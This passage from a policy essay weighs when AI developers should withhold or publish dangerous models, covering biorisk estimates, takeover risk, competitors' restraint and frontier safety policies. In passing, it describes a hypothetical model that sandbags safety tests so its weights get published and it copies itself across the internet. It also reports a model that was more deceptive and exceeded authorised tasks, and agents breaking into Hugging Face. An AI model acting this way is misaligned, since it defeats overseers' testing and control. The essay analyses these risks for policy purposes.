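If the developer learned nothing by waiting, it would lose b₁ and face the same risk one period later. It should then release the model at once if H is below 400 and never if H is above 400. Fisher (1997) makes the same point in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* about a company that can postpone building a factory until it knows the future price of its product. The option to postpone is valuable only because the company expects to learn that price.

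Most tests give a developer useful but inconclusive evidence. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model with probability λ and never gives a false alarm. The threshold then becomes b₂ + b₁/(qλ), provided that no one else will release an equivalent model and that passing the test lowers the risk enough to justify release. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models gives a threshold of 260. A test that catches only half doesn't help in this example, because immediate release is better than waiting when H is below 400, and the model is still too risky after passing when H is above 400.

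How the knowledge arises also matters. Fisher and Hanemann note that a company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out how much oil is there, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. It therefore makes sense to delay cutting the forest, while the need to learn about the oil is a reason to start drilling, though a few exploratory wells may be enough.

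A developer can measure in a laboratory how much a model helps a novice cause harm, or retrain the model as an attacker would, but it can't learn there how many people will try to misuse the model. It may also overlook some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's list of possible misuses of GPT-2, for example, left out filling the internet with low-quality text.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology whose harm becomes visible only through use. The more widely people adopt it, the more likely a regulator is to discover that it is harmful. Suppose the technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods but, if harmful, also does 2 units of damage in each, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. A regulator who could learn nothing should allow the technology only if the probability of harm is below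 50%. If full use for one period reveals whether the technology is harmful and the regulator can then stop it, allowing it is worthwhile up to a probability of about 66%.

If people can't stop using the technology once they start, the best policy depends on how optimistic the regulator is at first. An optimistic regulator who can learn about the harm over time should allow less early use than one who can't, because by the time the harm is discovered it will be too late to undo. A pessimistic regulator who can't learn would allow no use, but one who can may do better by allowing a little to find out whether the technology is harmful.

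Hosted access resembles Gans's reversible case and open weights the irreversible one, which is a good argument for trying hosted access first. Suppose that hosting the model for one period provides 8 of the 10 units of benefit, causes no lasting harm and shows whether publishing the weights would be dangerous. Delaying the weights then sacrifices only 2 units of benefit, and the threshold for H falls from 210 to 50. Even with an 80% chance that others would release a dangerous equivalent, the threshold is only 210.

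The argument for hosted release is weaker for biological weapons. Someone could use a hosted model to make a pathogen, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not eliminate the pathogen. Good safeguards reduce that danger, but they also limit what the developer learns, because few attackers will reveal what they would have done with an unprotected model.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

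In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some industries will be unable to stop using the technology, and a more capable technology will do more damage. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it a little less likely.

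In one illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the probability that it is still to come has fallen to about 8%. The illustration also rests on the assumptions that half of the industries using the technology could not stop using it and that the damage in an industry would be one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

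In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, because its growing capability would make a disaster worse and its long-run benefits would be so large that a few years' delay would matter little. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. The timetables depend heavily on the chosen inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. They also assume that society learns as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans disputes this assumption.

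The paper's other main result is that companies adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, a developer that received all the benefits of a release but bore only a tenth of the harm would wait only if H were above 2,100, instead of 210. A developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable is therefore weak evidence that it is acceptable to everyone else.

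Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe, because their capabilities are growing so quickly. A year without an attack is some evidence that the models available that year were safe, provided that somebody would have tried to misuse them. It is much weaker evidence about a stronger model that a developer is about to release.

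The 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends that campaigners in most cases wait for a small disaster before demanding government action, arguing that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened. The exception is where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power meets that test, because it would hide its plans until it was ready. Hacking does not, because governments would act long before criminals brought down the internet.

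The essay argues that bioterrorism is closer to hacking. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The essay predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first deaths at the earlier stage would cause governments to panic and ban open models. It acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between the two stages.

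A ban cannot recall weights people have already downloaded, so the plan works only if the models available when the ban takes effect are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. The plan is also mainly advice about how campaigners should spend their political influence, whereas a developer can keep its own model private without persuading anyone.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* suggests keeping open models a year or two behind the most advanced ones, so that people can find large risks and prepare for them before everyone has the capability. AISI estimates that the lag for hacking is four to seven months, which is much shorter.

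### A case for publishing a dangerous model

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The next month, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models that could give such help would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with offering them only as hosted services with good safeguards.

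Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, for a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to GDP beyond what the same models would add as hosted services. He doubted they would. Considering only ordinary benefits and harms, he thought publishing such models would be a mistake.

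Greenblatt still concluded that releasing open weights would probably do more good than harm, because he expects it to reduce the larger danger of an AI takeover, in which extremely powerful systems escape human control and may kill most or all people. He thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly 30%, and expects open weights to lower it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

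This benefit could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year because the risk it would reduce is so much larger. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. A release would prevent 100,000 of those deaths if it lowered the risk by about one part in 16,000. If it raised the risk by the same fraction, it would cause another 100,000 deaths and double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that open weights might raise the risk in some ways, for instance by helping outsiders make AI more capable. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a release would raise or lower the risk overall, a small effect that nobody has measured.

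Whether withholding is justified also depends on the alternatives to release. He says the benefits of open weights would be substantially smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company that accepted his reasoning could offer that access first. This might provide much of the research benefit without giving the weights to terrorists, though it would probably do less for public awareness.

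### Checking the estimate of deaths

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year rests mainly on a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models of this kind would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people with a 0.1-point increase. He does mention ways the danger could grow, such as a widely reported attack inspiring others, as happens with mass shootings.

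Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built an estimate from the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would try and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He considered only individuals and very small groups. He assumed AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. Six experts and five successful forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked a larger group, including 46 experts, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

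| Estimate | Effect of AI on the annual chance of an epidemic | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Rises by somewhat more than 0.1 points | 100,000 |
| Righetti | Rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Rises from 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | No estimate |

Righetti expects a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but far fewer deaths, because he expects most of these epidemics to be much less deadly than COVID-19. The experts estimate that the annual chance would rise by 1.2 percentage points, which would mean an average of 1,200 extra deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, but 360,000 if each killed 30 million.

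These harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare but enormous events account for most of the expected damage. The average harm can therefore be high even though nothing happens in most years and the median past attack killed nobody.

Heavy tails also make a single best estimate misleading. Righetti estimates 14,000 total deaths a year with AI's help, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 appears to be the median of his simulations, and the mean would be higher because a few results are so extreme. If his uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. The same adjustment raises his figure for extra deaths from 12,000 to about 50,000, half of Greenblatt's figure. If AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate of 14,000 total deaths would rise to 50,000, before any such adjustment.

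Righetti's work supports Greenblatt's view that the risk could be very large, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 100,000. Righetti compared AI help with no AI help, without further precautions, and did not separate open-weight models from hosted ones. Every figure also depends on models giving novices substantial practical help, which the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not clearly show.

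Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greenblatt's post, compared the figure with past deaths from epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, equivalent to about 2.4 million people today. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that by about 4%. Grilo did not know whether this was too high or too low, and the comparison is not enough to tell, since few past epidemics were deliberate.

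### Objections to the trade

Some commenters doubted that open releases help safety research much. One had found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and thought researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. Small models become dangerous later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data makes them little less useful, because their users mostly want help with mathematics or programming. A developer could therefore publish small models and withhold the largest, at least for a time. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use fairly large models and would increasingly use larger ones, but he agreed that further open releases might matter little for safety research.

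This objection is serious because the case for release depends on the most capable models adding benefits that smaller ones don't. If small models supply nearly all the research benefit, publishing the large ones adds little except the risk of a pandemic. The remaining argument for release is that the large models make the public more aware of AI's dangers, but this effect is hard to measure and may not lead to better decisions.

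Others thought Greenblatt had misjudged the danger. One pointed out that terrorists could already do a lot of damage cheaply without biological weapons, but rarely do. Greenblatt agreed that few people want to kill as many as possible, but his estimate requires only an occasional attempt by someone slightly competent. Another commenter asked how he had arrived at 0.1%, which they thought seemed too low.

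Two further objections concern the takeover risk. One commenter wrote that the COVID-19 pandemic seemed to make societies worse at thinking ahead, so a wave of biological attacks might damage people's judgement just when they had to make important decisions about AI. The commenter also warned that open weights would give states such as North Korea a model they could not have built. Greenblatt tentatively agreed with the comment. Another commenter imagined a dangerous model deliberately underperforming in its developer's safety tests. The developer would publish the weights, and the model could copy itself across the internet. If these effects outweigh the gain from research, a release increases both dangers.

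Greenblatt would oppose publishing more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once a model can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy itself without human help. He thinks publishing models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons would probably be harmful too, though he is less certain. He also opposes a release that would reveal major algorithmic advances to rivals who don't already know them. He might accept open weights for very capable models if researchers had largely solved the problem of controlling AI.

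Greenblatt wants developers to take precautions even with models whose release he would tolerate. He guesses that removing virology from the training data could cut the risk to a half or a third, although an attacker could train the model on virology later. Strict screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He expects such measures to be well worthwhile. If both worked as he hopes, even a small benefit might justify a release, but a developer can't count on screening that doesn't exist yet.

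### Who may accept the risk for others

Greenblatt calls the expected deaths "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for anyone to accept them. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting in a "unilateral and aggressive" way unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly that represents the public.

The people at risk have no part in the company's decision. A pandemic would kill many people who had never used the model, most of them outside the developer's country. They could not protect themselves by refusing to use it, as customers can with a product that seems dangerous.

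A supporter of release could answer that everyone, including these people, would be safer overall if the release lowered the risk of takeover by more than it raised the risk of a pandemic. This would be a good answer if the estimates were reliable. But informed people disagree about whether the overall effect is good or bad, and the company may profit from the release. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because the developer with the most favourable estimate is most likely to publish.

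The trade would also change who gets hurt, so by MacAskill's standard a small expected gain would not justify publishing the weights.

If Greenblatt is right, withholding the model also imposes a risk that people haven't agreed to, because keeping the weights private leaves them more exposed to an AI takeover. Consent alone therefore can't settle whether to release it. However, a developer that has withheld a model can still publish it after a legitimate body has considered the question. Unless the delay would be very harmful, that is a good reason to let that body decide first.

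No existing body could represent everyone a pandemic might affect. A citizens' assembly in one country would represent only a small share of them, but it would still be more impartial than the company. Greenblatt also asks companies to test their models properly for this danger and let independent experts examine the results and comment publicly, which they could do without waiting for an assembly. He says a company that wants to weaken its safety commitments should openly explain its reasons, including the real downsides, though he thinks few would.

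## Whether one developer's restraint changes what others do

The calculations so far mostly treat rivals' behaviour as fixed. In the example of waiting to find out whether a model is dangerous, others had an 80% chance of releasing a dangerous equivalent anyway, so waiting made sense only if the possible harm was above 1,010 units. If the developer's caution leads some of them to wait too, and the chance falls to 60%, the threshold drops to 10 + 10/(0.05 × 0.4), or 510. If rivals instead hurry to take the developer's customers and the chance rises to 90%, the threshold is 2,010. A fairly small influence on others can therefore halve or double the harm needed to justify waiting.

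### How restraint could spread

One developer may copy another's example. In September 2023, Anthropic published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how a company will manage severe risks as its models become more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed the idea. Within two and a half years, twelve developers had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

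This shows that a practice can spread, but publishing a policy costs a developer much less than withholding a profitable model. Governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 leading developers promised to write them, so some of the twelve might have published theirs without Anthropic's example.

A company may also be willing to hold back only if it expects others to do the same, which game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose five developers could each release the same harmful model. Each values a world without the model at 100 units and loses 30 by holding back, and a single release eliminates the benefit. A developer that gives each of the other four a 70% chance of holding back expects a benefit of 0.7⁴ × 100, or 24 units, from doing so itself. That is less than the 30 it would lose, so it releases the model. If it puts the chance at 80%, it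 expects 41 units and holds back. One company's public promise to hold back could lead others to do the same just by making them more optimistic about their rivals, provided they believe it.

Shared standards could provide that confidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability. OpenAI argues that cautious companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

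The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. To measure capability, OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code, so a rival that distrusts OpenAI would have little reason to rely on them.

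Customers and laws can spread restraint even among companies that distrust one another. If banks and hospitals bought only from developers with good safeguards, a careless developer would lose sales. But misuse often harms people who aren't the developer's customers, and they need the law to protect them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that developers' voluntary policies have formed a basis for rules in California, New York and the European Union. One developer's practice can therefore become a legal requirement for rivals that would not have copied it.

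National laws still don't cover developers in other countries. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and wrote that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate, out of self-interest, on preventing biological weapons made with AI. His reasoning resembles Hirshleifer's island example, in which a landowner who neglects a dike floods their own fields too. A pandemic could easily reach the country whose developer made it possible. A government would have less reason to cooperate on preventing fake sexual images or fraud aimed at foreigners.

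### How restraint could backfire

Restraint can put a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. A rival without these precautions could use that time and computing to improve its product.

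A cautious company that falls behind may also lose influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". More careful companies could also become unable to do safety research. This is a reasonable concern for a company whose research or example makes the industry safer. But any company can use the same argument to justify staying in business, and outsiders can't easily tell how much influence it would lose.

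Other developers may not follow an example if they think it is a publicity stunt, as critics said of both GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. A company's caution is more convincing when it clearly loses money by it. Developers may be just as suspicious of a company that asks for rules. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied in his July statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that a proposed American ban on companies using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals from using them.

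### Facial recognition

A less cautious company may supply what others refuse to sell. In 2011, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built facial-recognition technology for identifying people and decided to withhold it. In December 2018, Google announced that it would not offer a general-purpose facial-recognition service until it had worked through important technology and policy questions.

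Clearview AI, a small American start-up, built a face-search tool anyway. It copied photographs from social networks and other websites, and its customers could upload a picture of a stranger to find matching photographs and links to where they had appeared. When Kashmir Hill revealed the company's work in The New York Times in January 2020, it had collected more than 3 billion images. Clearview said that over 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year.

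Hill's article appeared almost nine years after Schmidt's statement, but Google's restraint probably explains only part of that delay. Facial recognition became far more accurate during those years, so a start-up might not have been able to build such a service in 2011 even with Google's encouragement.

Large companies seemed to influence one another in June 2020, during the American protests against police violence. Over four days, IBM left the general facial-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. They may have been copying one another or responding to the same protests. But Clearview kept selling facial recognition to the police. It had no other products whose reputation it needed to protect, and it now had fewer competitors.

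Laws restricted Clearview more than its competitors' example had. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under an Illinois law that requires consent before a business collects a person's faceprint. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. It could still sell to police in other states. Several European regulators fined the company, but the Dutch regulator, which added a €30.5 million fine in 2024, said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed Clearview's behaviour. Since February 2025, the European Union has also banned building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

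These laws reduced the number of people who could use the service but did not eliminate the service. They worked best where a court had power over the company. Clearview also ran the service itself, so it could cut off customers when a settlement required it. A developer that had published its model's weights could not cut off users, even if it wanted to comply.

### What safety policies say about less careful rivals

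OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all account for the possibility of less careful rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

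OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's). The third condition is a test of marginal risk. If attackers can already use an equally good model without protections, weaker safeguards at OpenAI may add little harm.

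Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it would revise the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google considers that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google also weighs factors such as the effectiveness of its own safeguards and the history of similar harms. It can also accept the same level of protection against theft that other developers use for similar models.

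An earlier version warned more broadly that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me* criticised this warning. The overview of the 2026 version omits it but still notes that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Anthropic has made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do. The table gives the July version. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

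| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
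| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would strongly consider a pause |

The promises closely follow the replaceability argument. In the first situation, no substitute is coming soon, so Anthropic can keep the capability scarce by itself. In the second, everyone else is being careful, so Anthropic's carelessness would make the difference. In the last, a pause might achieve little because the competitor would go ahead. The third promise could help good practice spread, because one company's improvement gives Anthropic a reason to make the same one.

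Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if a competitor is careless. But Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, such as filters and measures against theft, whatever other companies do.

One argument for such clauses is that a company may not keep an unconditional promise when doing so puts it at a serious disadvantage. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the company would break its promise in that situation, it is better for the public to know in advance. A conditional promise may also encourage restraint, because a developer has less to fear from adopting precautions if it knows its rivals will match them.

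However, three companies with similar models might each use the other two's weak safeguards as an excuse to weaken their own, which is the earlier problem of ten developers releasing the same harmful model at once. Google's clause sets no limit on how far a developer can weaken its safeguards for this reason. OpenAI's last condition, if it means what it seems to, does set one, because the least careful developer could never invoke it and the others would have to stay above that developer's level.

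The policies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes its safeguards, so it keeps them when it is unsure. Anthropic's first two promises apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and the company admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. It has therefore promised less for cases where it is unsure, even if a delay would have worked.

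Relaxing a safeguard may also help honest users less than it seems, because they could switch to a rival's unprotected model. The main loss from keeping the safeguard might then be the company's own sales. The safeguard in the earlier example stopped 9 of a model's 10 units of monthly harm and 0.4 of its 4 units of benefit. If the rival's model could replace nine-tenths of the lost misuse, the safeguard would still prevent 0.9 units of harm, which is more than the benefit lost even if no honest users switched. Dropping it would then do net good only if the rival's model could replace nearly all of that misuse.

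### Cautious decisions in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

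This was real restraint, but it reveals little about whether restraint can prevent misuse. A model that deceives its users mostly harms the developer's own customers and reputation. OpenAI could prevent that harm without any rival's cooperation, because users who switched to another company's more reliable model would be better off. But a criminal who wants a hacking tool is no less dangerous after switching to another supplier.

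OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed their training. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Neither report suggests that one company slowed down because the other had, although each delay may have reduced the other company's competitive disadvantage from waiting.

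OpenAI published its proposal for shared standards a few hours after Anthropic's Amodei presented ideas for laws on the pace of AI development. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligent AI than risk losing control of humanity's future, and urged other leading laboratories to adopt the same principle. The two companies seem to agree that they need common rules, but have not yet agreed on any in these proposals.

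The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. Good auditors could help with the problem OpenAI described, because companies would no longer have to rely on one another's word. But the accord commits companies to check for risks, not to withhold a dangerous model. It also does not include Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the most likely substitutes. The accord is evidence that a government can get rivals to accept the same procedures, but it is too early to know whether they will behave differently.

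The strongest case of coordinated restraint that year concerned research findings. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods. Both were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

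Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that joint statements by the two companies are rare. The companies took the same precautions and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This shows that rivals can coordinate, but not that one company's caution persuaded the other. Withholding a popular product would be a harder test, because keeping a mathematical method secret loses a company few customers.

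The discoveries also support the view that capabilities are hard to contain, since two laboratories found such weaknesses within months of each other. Secrecy can still be useful because it gives defenders time to move to newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one widely used method, a day after the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster change.

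The companies could not keep everything secret if they wanted people to act. Without their announcement, many organisations would have had less reason to hurry. But attackers also learned from it that there was something to find, and that knowledge may help a rival laboratory decide where to look.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Their statement suggests that they are continuing it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for careful disclosure but against slower research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so a pause could leave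 defenders unaware of a weakness that an adversary had already found. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

Goldwasser's argument supports doing research more strongly than it would support publishing an attack. A defender who finds a weakness first can start replacing the system, even if others will find it later. Publishing the method immediately would give attackers the same knowledge before the replacement was ready. That others will probably catch up is a reason to continue the research and use the lead time quickly, but it does not make secrecy pointless.

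### Opposing a tolerable release to set a precedent

Some people would oppose even a fairly safe open-weight release, to set a precedent before a more dangerous model arrives. Greenblatt is not persuaded, because he thinks campaigners would get into big fights over a demand they might not fully believe in, and that winning would do little to prevent later releases. Open-weight models are popular with many important groups, so campaigners could also lose influence they need for something else.

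Greenblatt also guesses that large companies and governments will probably not want to publish the weights of much more capable models anyway. If so, a precedent would add little. He admits that they might underestimate what a model can do, and that a company might have commercial reasons to publish even a very capable one.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post said that some people should call dangerous releases a terrible idea in advance, so that others will trust them if something goes wrong. People can earn that trust by making honest predictions, which Greenblatt supports, without campaigning against a release they think does more good than harm. Exaggerating the danger could make others trust them less, as the continuing criticism of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 suggests.

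A developer can set a precedent with its own model more easily, since it doesn't have to win a political fight. But it still gives up the benefits of the release, and the example is useful only if others follow it. With b = 10 and h = 4, withholding a mostly beneficial model for six months loses 36 units. If the example had a 5% chance of leading a rival to delay a later model that would do 500 units of net harm, and the delay prevented all of it, the expected gain would be only 25 units. The chance would have to exceed 7.2% for the gain to outweigh the loss, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

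Greenblatt would instead press companies to keep the safety promises they have already made. Such pressure makes promises more believable to rivals deciding whether to hold back. He also asks companies that weaken their promises to be open about it. Anthropic partly did this when it announced that it might not pause alone and explained why, before the situation it feared had arisen.
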